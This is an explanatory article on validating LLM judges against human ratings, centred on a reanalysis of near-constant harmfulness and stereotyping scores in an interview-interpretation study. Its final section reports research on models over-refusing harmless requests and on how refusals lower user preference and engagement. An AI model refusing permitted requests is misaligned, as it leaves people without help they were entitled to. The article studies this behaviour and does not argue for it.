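# Near-constant harmfulness and stereotyping scores from LLM judges, and their negative correlations with human quality ratings

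## Background: how LLM judges are checked against human ratings

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that researchers or developers prompt to score another model's outputs. The judge receives an output, usually with the question or source text it was based on, and returns a number or a label, often with a short explanation. Human raters can do the same job, but they are slow and expensive, and much of what language models write can't be checked against an answer key.

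A judge may score one output at a time, compare two, or rank a longer list, with or without a reference answer, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025). A judge that scores outputs one at a time normally works from a rubric, a written scoring guide. Each quality in the guide is a rubric dimension. For example, in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), Han, Shin and colleagues had a judge score one-sentence interpretations of teacher interviews for faithfulness, correctness, coherence, harmfulness and stereotyping.

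*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviews 3,334 conference papers on natural language generation (NLG). LLM judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% of the papers from 2025, slightly more than the 43% that used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, only 254 (37%) compared its scores with human ones.

In a validation study, people rate a sample of outputs, the judge scores the same outputs, and researchers compare the two sets of scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) did this on a large scale for toxicity in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They had a model write sentences of deliberately varied toxicity, kept 521 of them, and recruited 15 people to rate each sentence from 1 to 7. The average of the 15 ratings served as the true value. They then ran 120 versions of the judge (ten models, three levels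 of prompt detail, four rating scales) and converted every score to the 1-to-7 range.

Most studies are smaller. For *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a paper on stereotyping in language models, two of the authors labelled 150 responses by hand, using the same yes-or-no stereotype label as the judge, so both were answering the same question. A correlation can also be computed between ratings of different qualities, and some studies correlate a judge's harmfulness scores with human ratings of coherence or accuracy.

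### The statistics

Take four outputs that a person and a judge have each scored from 1 to 5.

| Output | Human rating | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

The Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. With x for the judge's scores, y for the human ratings, and x̄ and ȳ for their means:

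r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Both means are 3. The judge's scores differ from their mean by −1, −1, 0 and 2, and the human ratings differ from theirs by −2, −1, 1 and 2. The products of these pairs sum to 2 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 7, which is the top of the fraction. The squared differences sum to 6 and 10, so the bottom is √(6 × 10), or about 7.75, and r is about 0.90. Real judges often do much worse on individual dimensions. In the papers that Yang and colleagues had people read in full, the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4.

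The Spearman rank correlation, written ρ (rho), is the Pearson formula applied to ranks instead of raw scores, so only the order of the outputs matters. Tied outputs each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied. The judge gave A and B the same score, so they split ranks 1 and 2 and each gets 1.5. The judge's ranks are then 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 4, against human ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4. This gives ρ = 4.5/√22.5, or about 0.95.

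Textbooks also give a shortcut, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the gap between an output's two ranks and n is the number of outputs. The shortcut is exact only when there are no ties. With a single tie, it is barely off (0.950 instead of 0.949). But if the judge had given all four outputs the same score, they would all share rank 2.5 and the shortcut would return 0.5, which looks like a respectable correlation even though the judge did not distinguish between the outputs.

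Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between the two scores:

MAE = Σ|x − y| / n

The gaps in the example are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the MAE is 0.5 points. The MAE uses the absolute value of each gap. With their signs kept, the gaps are +1, 0, −1 and 0, and their average, usually called bias, is zero, which would make the judge look perfect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff saw this in real data. Their toxicity judges had an average bias of only 0.16 points in either direction, yet 83% of the versions had an MAE above 0.5.

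Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the two scores are identical. Here the scores match on B and D, two of the four outputs, so raw agreement is 50%. Unlike raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and related statistics correct for matches that would happen by chance.

A judge can do well on one of these statistics and badly on another. If a judge scored every output one point below the human rating, r and ρ would both be 1, because a constant gap doesn't affect correlation, but the MAE would be one point and raw agreement would be zero. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges and found that 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on Cohen's kappa.

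### When a score does not vary

Suppose now that the judge gives all four outputs a 1. The mean is 1, so x − x̄ is zero for every output. Every product on top of the Pearson fraction is zero. On the bottom, Σ(x − x̄)² is zero too, and so is its product with anything else:

r = 0 / √(0 × 10) = 0/0

Zero divided by zero is undefined, so reporting the correlation as 0 would be wrong. A correlation of 0 means that both scores vary but have no linear relation. Spearman's ρ is also undefined, because identical scores produce identical ranks.

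If one set of scores is constant, SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns "not a number" instead of a correlation and issues a warning. It also has a warning for nearly constant scores, but this is meant to catch rounding errors, so it appears only when the spread of the scores is less than about a ten-trillionth of their mean. For scores of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, SciPy returns a correlation without any warning.

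The floor of a scale is its lowest value, and the ceiling is its highest. A score is saturated when it takes the same or nearly the same value on almost every item, which can happen at either end of the scale. On a 1-to-5 harmfulness scale where 1 means harmless, harmless outputs should cluster at the floor. On a coherence scale where 5 is best, well-written outputs should cluster at the ceiling.

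### Single outputs and whole models

Researchers can correlate scores at two levels. An item-level correlation treats each output as one data point. For a model-level correlation (some papers say "system-level"), researchers first average the scores of each model and then correlate the averages. The results can be very far apart. In this made-up case, three models have each answered the same two prompts:

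| Model | Human ratings | Judge scores | Human mean | Judge mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 4 | 4 |

The judge's average score for each model matches the human average exactly, so r is 1 at the model level. Across the six individual outputs, r is −0.2, because for every model the judge scored the first answer higher and the people scored the second higher. Someone could rely on this judge to choose between the models, but would do worse than chance using it to pick out bad answers.

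There is also a method in between. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a study of how well models fill gaps in stories, gives a formula that correlates the models' scores separately for each prompt and then averages the results:

r = (1/n) Σ r(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

Here Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the two sets of scores that the models received on prompt i, and n is the number of prompts. In the made-up case this also gives 1, because the judge ranks P, Q and R in the same order as the people do on each prompt. The method needs scores to vary within every prompt, because a prompt on which all the models get the same score again contributes 0/0.

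The main argument for comparing ratings at the model level is that averaging removes a lot of noise, but it also leaves few data points. *FindLink* (2026), a study of how models assess scientific connections, found a correlation of 0.958 between the judge's and the reviewers' averages for 12 systems, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.854 to 0.989. Even with a correlation this high, one system averaged 3.48 from the reviewers and 2.25 from the judge, on a scale of 0 to 5. Weaker correlations are much harder to estimate precisely. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared human and judge ratings of how 25 models behave. For deference, the tendency to withhold judgment and stay within the request, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.59, so the data could not show whether the correlation was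 positive or negative.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether a procedure gives the same result when repeated. Validity is whether the scores reflect the quality they are supposed to measure. Random error reduces reliability, and systematic error reduces validity. A judge that gives every text a 1 for harmfulness is perfectly reliable, but that is no evidence that it can recognise harm.

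Contreras had the 25 models fill in a questionnaire about their own behaviour. Their answers were extremely stable from one run to the next, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' actual outputs was only 0.09.

Convergent validity is evidence that a score correlates with other measures of the same quality. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, early work on LLM judges relied mainly on this kind of evidence, in the form of correlations with human ratings. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for documenting judges, notes that this check is still the usual last step but covers only one aspect of validity.

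Discriminant validity is evidence that a score does not track qualities it isn't meant to measure. A harmfulness score should correlate strongly with human ratings of harmfulness, but there is no general reason for it to correlate strongly with human ratings of coherence, and a strong correlation there may indicate a problem. LLM judges have a known weakness in this area because their scores often fail to separate dimensions such as fluency and relevance.

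### How far human ratings can serve as the standard

These checks treat human ratings as the truth, even though raters disagree with each other, more on some dimensions than on others. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured agreement among their raters with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.86 for the sentiment of a sentence and 0.68 for its toxicity. Agreement about single outputs was far lower on the more abstract traits that Contreras studied. The intraclass correlation, another measure that reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.18 for responsiveness to 0.43 for guardedness.

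Noise of this kind limits the correlations any validation study can find. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂ (each between 0 and 1), the expected correlation between them is at most √(r₁ × r₂), however closely the underlying quantities match. Contreras estimated the reliability of his averaged human ratings at 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the trait, which capped the correlations he could expect between questionnaire and human ratings at 0.55 to 0.78. A modest correlation may therefore reflect noise in the human ratings as much as flaws in the measure being checked.

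Judges are also harder to check against human ratings when they and the human raters follow different instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how papers used SummEval, a popular collection of human-rated summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. Later papers had judges score the same summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and sometimes with a different definition of fluency or none.

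More raters and clearer instructions can reduce noise, but they help less with items that have no single correct rating, a condition known as rating indeterminacy. Suppose a teacher says in an interview that the girls in her class tend to ask for help sooner than the boys, and a model repeats this in a summary. One reader might say the summary isn't stereotyping because it reports what the teacher observed, while another might say it is because it generalises about girls. A careful reader may find both answers defensible, but on most rating forms they have to choose one.

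The forced choice can distort the comparison with a judge. For example, people and a judge might agree completely about which answers are defensible for each of 100 outputs, 20 of which are open in this way. If the people answer "no" on the open cases and the judge answers "yes", raw agreement drops to 80%, and the study counts 20 errors even though both answers were defensible in each case. A study can address this by letting raters mark every answer they consider acceptable, or by including a rule for open cases in the instructions.

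Harmfulness and stereotyping scores have most of these problems at once. Ordinary material, such as interviews with teachers about mathematics, contains very little harm for a judge to find, so the scores cluster at the bottom of the scale. Researchers still correlate them with human quality ratings, and the correlation is sometimes strongly negative. What does a negative correlation with a nearly constant safety score mean, and can such a score give an evaluator any useful information?

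## The study that reported the negative correlations

Han and colleagues asked whether an LLM judge could help researchers choose a model. People who study interviews increasingly use language models to interpret what was said, and they often pick one without comparing it with others. If a judge's scores matched those of trained readers, a research team could use the judge to compare several models cheaply.

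Five models each wrote a one-sentence interpretation of 712 excerpts from eight interviews with school mathematics teachers, for a total of 3,560 outputs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Alibaba's Qwen 3-32B and Cohere's Command R+. Some excerpts are only fragments of conversation, such as "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", for which one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished.

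The judge was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Han and colleagues ran it through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS) that has ready-made prompts for judging. They used Bedrock's built-in metrics for all five dimensions, from Faithfulness to Stereotyping.

Trained evaluators rated 60 of the outputs, 12 from each model. Three people scored each output from 1 to 5 on interpretive accuracy, nuance preservation (whether the sentence kept implied or secondary meanings), and interpretive coherence (whether it read as a single clear, well-formed statement). The composite score was the average of the three. Nobody rated the outputs for harm or stereotyping, so the study has no human ratings to compare with the judge's scores on those two dimensions.

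Individual raters agreed only modestly, with intraclass correlations of 0.49 to 0.55. Averaging three raters' scores raised the reliability to 0.78 for accuracy and 0.74 for the other two criteria, and Han and colleagues used these averages throughout. They then correlated the ratings with the judge's scores at the model level, so each correlation has only five data points.

### What the judge had to decide

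Bedrock uses a different prompt for each metric, as AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge* explains. AWS's *Anthropicv2Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives the wording for version 2 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Harmfulness, the judge sees the original request and the model's response and decides whether the response contains harmful content. The definition covers harmful information and undesired content "such as insults, hate, violence, sexual, stereotyping, etc." The judge writes an explanation of fewer than 30 words, then answers yes (scored 1) or no (scored 0).

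The Stereotyping prompt has the same yes-or-no format. The judge has to check for "bias or stereotypical content against a certain group of people", which suggests that only hostile stereotypes count. But the short definition in AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* also includes positive ones, so it's unclear how the judge should treat a remark that a certain group is naturally good at mathematics.

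Some of the instructions are awkward for interview research. The Harmfulness prompt counts a response as harmful even when it is summarising harmful content from the request, and its definition of harm includes stereotyping. If a teacher generalises about girls and a model reports the remark accurately, the instructions require the judge to flag the model's sentence. The Stereotyping prompt also requires a yes when a response states a stereotype and then rejects it. A flag may therefore reflect what the teacher said, and a less complete interpretation could avoid it by omitting the remark.

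Han and colleagues do not say which of the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed by AWS they used. This probably makes little difference to the prompts. In AWS's *Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which gives no version number and covers a related type of evaluation, the Harmfulness wording is identical and the Stereotyping wording differs only in typographical details. AWS also uses both prompts unchanged with the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the two versions could answer the same prompt differently, and the data contain so few flags that a handful of different answers would matter.

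Repeating the study exactly may no longer be possible. Educative's *The final countdown for Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025) reports that AWS announced March 1, 2026 as the model's end-of-life date on Bedrock, although AWS's list of judges still includes it. A repeat with a newer judge could at least use the same two safety prompts, since both appear word for word in AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*.

### The scores and the correlations

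These are the average human ratings for each model:

| Model | Accuracy | Nuance | Interpretive coherence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 3.250 | 3.028 | 4.167 | 3.481 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.611 | 3.083 | 4.056 | 3.583 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.833 | 3.528 | 4.778 | 4.046 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.250 | 3.222 | 4.861 | 3.778 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 3.750 | 3.250 | 4.833 | 3.944 |

Bedrock reports every metric on a scale from 0 to 1. To make the judge's scores comparable with the human ratings, Han and colleagues stretched them to run from 1 to 5, using the equivalent of this formula:

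rescaled score = 1 + 4 × Bedrock score

On the new scale, a "no" for Harmfulness is a 1 and a "yes" is a 5. The judge's averages were:

| Model | Faithfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Harmfulness | Stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 4.251 | 4.371 | 4.997 | 1.011 | 1.011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.728 | 3.815 | 4.882 | 1.000 | 1.022 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.573 | 4.893 | 5.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
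| Llama 4 Scout | 4.820 | 4.958 | 4.994 | 1.006 | 1.006 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 4.851 | 4.963 | 5.000 | 1.006 | 1.006 |

Faithfulness and Correctness vary by more than a point between models. Harmfulness and Stereotyping barely leave the floor, and the highest average in either column is 1.022 on a scale that goes up to 5. Han and colleagues nevertheless correlated all five metrics with the human ratings, using Spearman's ρ:

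| Judge metric | Accuracy | Nuance | Interpretive coherence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Correctness | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Harmfulness | −0.68 | −0.53 | 0.26 | −0.53 |
| Stereotyping | −0.55 | −0.87 | −0.67 | −0.87 |

Of all the metrics, Stereotyping has the strongest correlation with the composite, at −0.87 (p = .05). Coherence is next at 0.67 (p = .22), and Harmfulness is at −0.53 (p = .36). The columns for nuance and the composite are identical because the raters' average scores rank the five models in the same order on both.

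You can reproduce all 20 correlations from the averages in the first two tables. For example, the table below ranks the models from lowest to highest on Stereotyping and on the composite. Llama and Qwen tie on Stereotyping, so they share ranks 2 and 3. The mean rank is 3 in both columns, and the last column multiplies each model's two differences from that mean.

| Model | Composite rank | Stereotyping rank | Product |
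|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | −2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 4 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The products sum to −8.5. The squared distances sum to 10 for the composite and 9.5 for Stereotyping, so:

ρ = −8.5 / √(10 × 9.5) = −0.87

Because only the order counts, ρ would still be −0.87 if Gemini's Stereotyping average were 4.9 instead of 1.022.

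Han and colleagues' text is inconsistent with their table on Harmfulness. They write that it correlated negatively with the human ratings on all the criteria, and they repeat this in a note explaining why they left Harmfulness and Stereotyping out of the judge's composite score. But the table shows a correlation of +0.26 between Harmfulness and interpretive coherence, and recalculating it from the averages gives the same figure. Elsewhere they call the correlations "negative or negligible", which fits the table better. The slip has little effect on their conclusions, but the sign of the Harmfulness correlation depends on which human criterion is chosen.

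They also cite the large mean absolute errors of the two safety metrics, which range from 2.21 to 3.53 points. We can learn very little about the judge from these figures, because its safety scores are almost all 1, which makes the error roughly the average human rating minus 1. An ideal interpretation would get a 5 from the raters and a 1 for Harmfulness, which would count as an error of four points, the largest possible.

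### Eight flags in 3,560 outputs

Han and colleagues do not report how many outputs the judge flagged, but simple arithmetic on their averages recovers the numbers. A single flag raises one output's score from 1 to 5. Spread over 712 outputs, this raises the model's average by 4/712, or 0.0056. The number of flags is therefore:

flags = (average − 1) × 712 / 4

Gemini's Stereotyping average of 1.022 must correspond to 4 flags, because 0.022 × 178 = 3.9, the published averages are rounded, and flags come in whole numbers. By the same calculation, an average of 1.011 corresponds to 2 flags and an average of 1.006 to 1.

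| Model | Stereotyping flags | Harmfulness flags |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 4 |

The judge found stereotyping in 0.22% of the outputs and harm in 0.11%. The correlation of −0.87 comes from how eight flags happened to be distributed across five models.

The two columns of flags differ only for Gemini, which has four Stereotyping flags and no Harmfulness flags. It therefore has the highest Stereotyping score of the five models but ties with GPT-5.1 for the lowest Harmfulness score. This difference alone moves the correlation with the composite from −0.53 to −0.87, and the correlation with interpretive coherence from +0.26 to −0.67.

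The prompts list stereotyping as a kind of harmful content, so an output flagged for stereotyping should also get a Harmfulness flag. The judge flagged four of Gemini's outputs for stereotyping but none for harm, so at least half of the eight Stereotyping flags conflict with the judge's own Harmfulness verdicts. Perhaps the stereotyping was too mild to count as harmful, or the flags may have been false alarms. The totals don't show which explanation is right, or whether the flags for different models fell on the same excerpts.

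The human raters probably never saw a flagged output. The judge's averages cover all 712 outputs from each model, while the human averages cover only 12. (A single flag among 12 outputs would have raised a model's average by 0.33, far more than any of the published differences.) If the choice of outputs for rating had nothing to do with the flags, the expected number of Stereotyping flags among the 60 rated outputs is:

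8 × 12 / 712 = 0.13

There is about an 87% chance that the raters read none of the sentences that the judge flagged. In that case, they could not have marked a model down for them. For the correlation to show a link between stereotyping and quality, the flags would have to reflect a broader tendency in each model's writing, and one or two flags in 712 outputs are weak evidence of that.

Scores this low are normal for the service. The example report in AWS's customer guide, *LLM-as-a-judge on Amazon Bedrock Model Evaluation*, shows an average of 0.00 for harmfulness. The guide also includes code that calculates Spearman correlations between two models' scores and returns "undefined (constant scores)" if either model has the same score on every prompt. GPT-5.1 would trigger this message for Stereotyping, because all 712 of its scores are zero. The check would not have stopped the correlations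 in Han and colleagues' table, because the scores averaged by model take four different values for Stereotyping and three for Harmfulness.

### Coherence was saturated too

Han and colleagues found Coherence the most useful metric for comparing models because it had the strongest positive correlation with the human composite. But 59 of the 60 individual outputs had a Coherence score of 1.0, the highest value on Bedrock's original scale, so the metric did not help in their planned search for the outputs on which the judge and the raters disagreed most. They concluded that it worked mainly as a yes-or-no check for contradictions and reasoning errors.

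The prompt helps explain the result. AWS defines Coherence as logical cohesion between the arguments in a response, and the judge must give the top rating by default if a response requires no reasoning. A one-sentence interpretation of a teacher's remark seldom contains an argument, so one would expect nearly all of them to get the top rating. The human raters used a criterion with a similar name, but they judged whether the sentence was clear and well formed. The correlation between the two kinds of coherence was only 0.36, while Faithfulness and Correctness both reached 0.90 with human criteria whose names were less similar to theirs.

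The same arithmetic applies to Coherence, where scores are near the top of the scale. Coherence has five levels, and each step down on one output lowers a model's average by 1/712, or 0.0014. GPT-5.1 and Qwen lost no steps, Command R+ lost 2, Llama lost 4 and Gemini lost 84. The judge did detect a difference in Gemini's outputs, and the raters also ranked Gemini low, fourth of the five models. But the order of the other four models depends on only six steps in 2,848 outputs. Much of the 0.67 correlation is therefore no better supported than the −0.87 for Stereotyping, even though only the 0.67 looks like a success for the judge.

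Unlike the two safety metrics, Faithfulness and Correctness varied enough to show where the judge and the raters disagreed. The raters gave the sentence about the astonished interviewer an average of 4.89, but the judge gave it a 2 for Faithfulness because it introduced information that was "not explicitly stated". In another excerpt, someone says little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this a 5 for Faithfulness and the raters gave it 2.22. Han and colleagues concluded that the judge rewarded closeness to the literal topic and penalised reasonable inferences about what a speaker meant.

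### What Han and colleagues concluded

The study's main advice is to use a judge to weed out weak models and leave the final choice to people. The judge's composite, which averages Faithfulness, Correctness and Coherence, had a correlation of 0.60 with the human composite (p = .28). Both composites ranked Command R+ and Gemini in the bottom two, in opposite order. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since two random rankings of five models would share the same bottom two one time in ten.

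They conclude that the two safety metrics, Harmfulness and Stereotyping, do not meaningfully reflect interpretive quality, and that researchers doing this kind of work can leave them out. They do not claim that stereotyping makes interpretations worse, or that the negative correlations reveal anything about the models. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the flag counts support it better than the correlations do, because a metric that gives the same score to more than 99.7% of outputs can't help anyone choose between interpretations of ordinary interviews.

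That conclusion is about interpretive quality, however, and doesn't address whether a team's outputs contain stereotypes. The eight flagged sentences would be the natural place to start on that question. Han and colleagues published their analysis scripts but could not release the excerpts or the models' outputs because the interviews contain identifying information, so outside readers can't check whether those sentences contain stereotypes.

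## What a minus sign means: score direction, different qualities and real trade-offs

A negative correlation between a safety score and a quality rating can mean that raters prefer the safer outputs or the less safe ones, depending on whether a high score means more safe or less safe. The −0.87 correlation between Stereotyping and the human composite would therefore be easy to misread even if it were not a chance result of eight flags and a fresh set of 3,560 outputs gave the same figure.

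### Score direction

Score direction is whether a high number means a good or bad result. A 5 is the best possible score on the three human criteria and on Faithfulness, Correctness and Coherence, but the worst on Harmfulness and Stereotyping. The negative correlation therefore means that models with more harmfulness or stereotyping flags got lower human ratings, as most people would expect.

To compare the metrics fairly, we can turn the two safety scales around, a step known as reverse coding. On a scale from 1 to 5:

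reversed score = 6 − score

GPT-5.1's Stereotyping average of 1.000 becomes 5.000, and Gemini's 1.022 becomes 4.978. Reversing one scale changes the sign of a correlation but not its size. The mean absolute error (MAE) has to be recalculated, and these are the results against the human composite:

| Judge metric | ρ | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping, reversed | 0.87 | 1.22 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 1.21 |
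| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Correctness | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Harmfulness, reversed | 0.53 | 1.23 |

Stereotyping now has the highest correlation of the five. If Bedrock had called the metric "freedom from stereotypes" and scored a clean output as 1 instead of 0, the same verdicts would have made it the study's best predictor of human ratings.

Its MAE also falls, from 2.76 to 1.22, close to that of Coherence. The lower MAE is not impressive, because a judge that gave every output a 5 would have an MAE of 1.23. One that gave every output a 4 would have an MAE of 0.25, lower than that of any of the five metrics.

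Score direction can also make papers that agree seem to conflict. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety, security and privacy, reports a correlation of +0.836 between models' safety scores and their rates of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports −0.893 between violations and over-refusal for seven Claude models. In both papers, models that were better at avoiding harm also refused more harmless requests. The signs differ because SSP-Bench scores safety, so higher is better, while the robot study counts violations, so higher is worse.

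For a safety score and a human quality rating, there are four possibilities:

| | Raters prefer the safer outputs | Raters prefer the less safe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| High score = harmful | Negative | Positive |
| High score = safe | Positive | Negative |

The −0.87 correlation for Stereotyping belongs in the top left. If models had to give up quality to avoid stereotypes, it would have been positive.

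### Is a negative correlation a reason to leave a metric out?

The judge's composite in the interview study omits both safety metrics, and Han and colleagues give their negative correlations as the reason. Written out in full, the argument seems to be:

1. Harmfulness and Stereotyping correlate negatively with the human ratings of quality.
2. A metric that correlates negatively with ratings of quality is irrelevant to quality.
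3. A composite score for quality should contain only relevant metrics.
4. Therefore, the composite should leave out Harmfulness and Stereotyping.

The opening premise is true except for the one positive figure for Harmfulness, and it's reasonable to keep irrelevant metrics out of a composite. But a negative correlation doesn't make a metric irrelevant. The number of strokes a golfer takes correlates negatively with skill, yet it is a good measure of skill. An irrelevant metric should have a correlation near zero. A metric with a correlation of −1 would predict the raters' order perfectly if its scores were reversed.

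A metric can correlate positively with quality without being relevant to it. If the better models happened to write longer sentences, word count would correlate with quality, but few researchers would want it in a composite for interpretive quality.

A better argument for leaving Harmfulness and Stereotyping out is that the composite is supposed to estimate how well a sentence interprets what a teacher said, and they measure something else. This holds whether their correlations are −0.87, 0 or +0.87. A team that also cares about stereotypes can report those scores separately or set a limit that every model has to meet.

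In this case the decision made no difference to the ranking. Because the safety scores are almost constant, including them adds nearly the same amount to every model's total:

| Judge composite | ρ with human composite | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safety metrics, as published | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| With both, reversed | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| With both, not reversed | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The bottom row has the smallest error, although it raises a model's score for being harmful. The judge's other averages are higher than the human ones, and two scores close to 1 lower the composite towards the human averages.

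In other settings, choosing components by their correlations can make worthless metrics look valid. A metric that ranks five models at random can produce 120 possible orders. Of these, 57 correlate positively with the human order, and their average correlation is 0.44. A team that tries several such metrics and keeps those with positive correlations will therefore have components that seem to agree moderately well with people. Averaging these components will tend to raise the correlation further, because their random differences partly cancel out.

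Reversing every metric that correlates negatively with the human ratings has much the same effect, with an average correlation of 0.42. A scale's definition should determine its direction, and researchers should choose the components before they look at the human ratings. If they can't, they need to test the finished composite on models they didn't use to choose the components.

### Why flagged outputs might get lower ratings

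Interpretive quality and stereotyping are different, but they can overlap. If a model adds a stereotype that the teacher never expressed, its interpretation is inaccurate, and raters should lower the accuracy score even if nobody asked them about stereotypes. Invented stereotypes lower the correlation between flags and quality, while accurately reported ones, which Bedrock's prompts also count, raise it. A team can't tell from the sign alone how many of each it has.

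A single fault in the output could also both lower its human rating and lead a judge to flag it. Han and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro often stopped in the middle of a sentence. One of its interpretations ends with "that you recognize as evidence of mathematical". Raters will mark such a sentence down, and a judge may misread it. For example, "girls struggle when the class is too loud for anyone to think" looks much more like a stereotype if it ends after "struggle".

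Gemini had half of the eight Stereotyping flags, so this explanation is worth checking against the sentences themselves. But it can't fully explain the correlation, which is even stronger across the other four models, at −0.95, although that figure depends on only four flags.

Another possibility is that the judge's safety score partly reflects its general opinion of the output. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this problem in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, with instructions not to mix the criteria. The scores for most pairs of criteria still had a rank correlation above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that the five scores behave almost like one.

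If a judge doesn't separate safety from general quality, it will give weak answers worse safety scores even when they are harmless. On a scale where a high number means harm, those scores will correlate negatively with quality. However, six of the ten pairs among five criteria don't involve safety, so a result for "most pairs" doesn't show that the judges failed to separate safety from the other criteria. The judges were also small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

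Bedrock's separate prompts may not solve the problem. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score one criterion at a time, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models didn't, so they concluded that joint scoring was not the cause.

The interview study can't show whether Bedrock's safety scores have this fault, because nobody rated the outputs for harm. Even a weak correlation with interpretive quality would have been poor evidence of discriminant validity, since a score that hardly varies may not track harm either.

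### When safer answers really do get worse ratings

Developers usually want chat models to be both helpful and harmless, but the two aims can conflict. A refusal is the clearest example. It contains nothing harmful, so it normally gets the best possible safety score, but the person who asked gets no help.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares older and newer versions of several models and places refusals in the lowest category of the harmfulness scale. The Claude models refused most often, which contributed to their low harmfulness scores. The paper therefore recommends reading harm scores alongside refusal rates.

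Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, measured how much users dislike refusals. He took 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two models' answers to their question and pick the better one. A trained classifier separated ordinary answers from "ethical refusals", which cite harm or norms, and "technical refusals", which cite a limitation such as a lack of current data. He then had two LLM judges compare the same pairs. The table shows how often each kind of answer won:

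| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 27% | 24% |

Some of the gap between users and judges exists because users declared far more ties, which lowers all win rates among users. A regression that controlled for answer length and the type of opposing answer still found a large difference. An ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal reduced it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o.

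These judges chose which answer was better overall and did not score harm. A judge that scores only harm has even less reason to give a refusal a low score, so its scores could differ more from users' preferences.

People also tend to get refusals on unusual or risky questions, and they may behave differently after asking one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, reduced this problem by using the partial randomness of chat models' output. Because of it, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation in two large collections of conversations to estimate whether a refusal made people less likely to send another message.

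In 7 of the 13 model-dataset combinations that he could measure precisely, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-3.5-Turbo in one dataset, the estimate was positive, apparently because persistent users kept retrying the refused request. Sending another message is therefore an imperfect sign of satisfaction.

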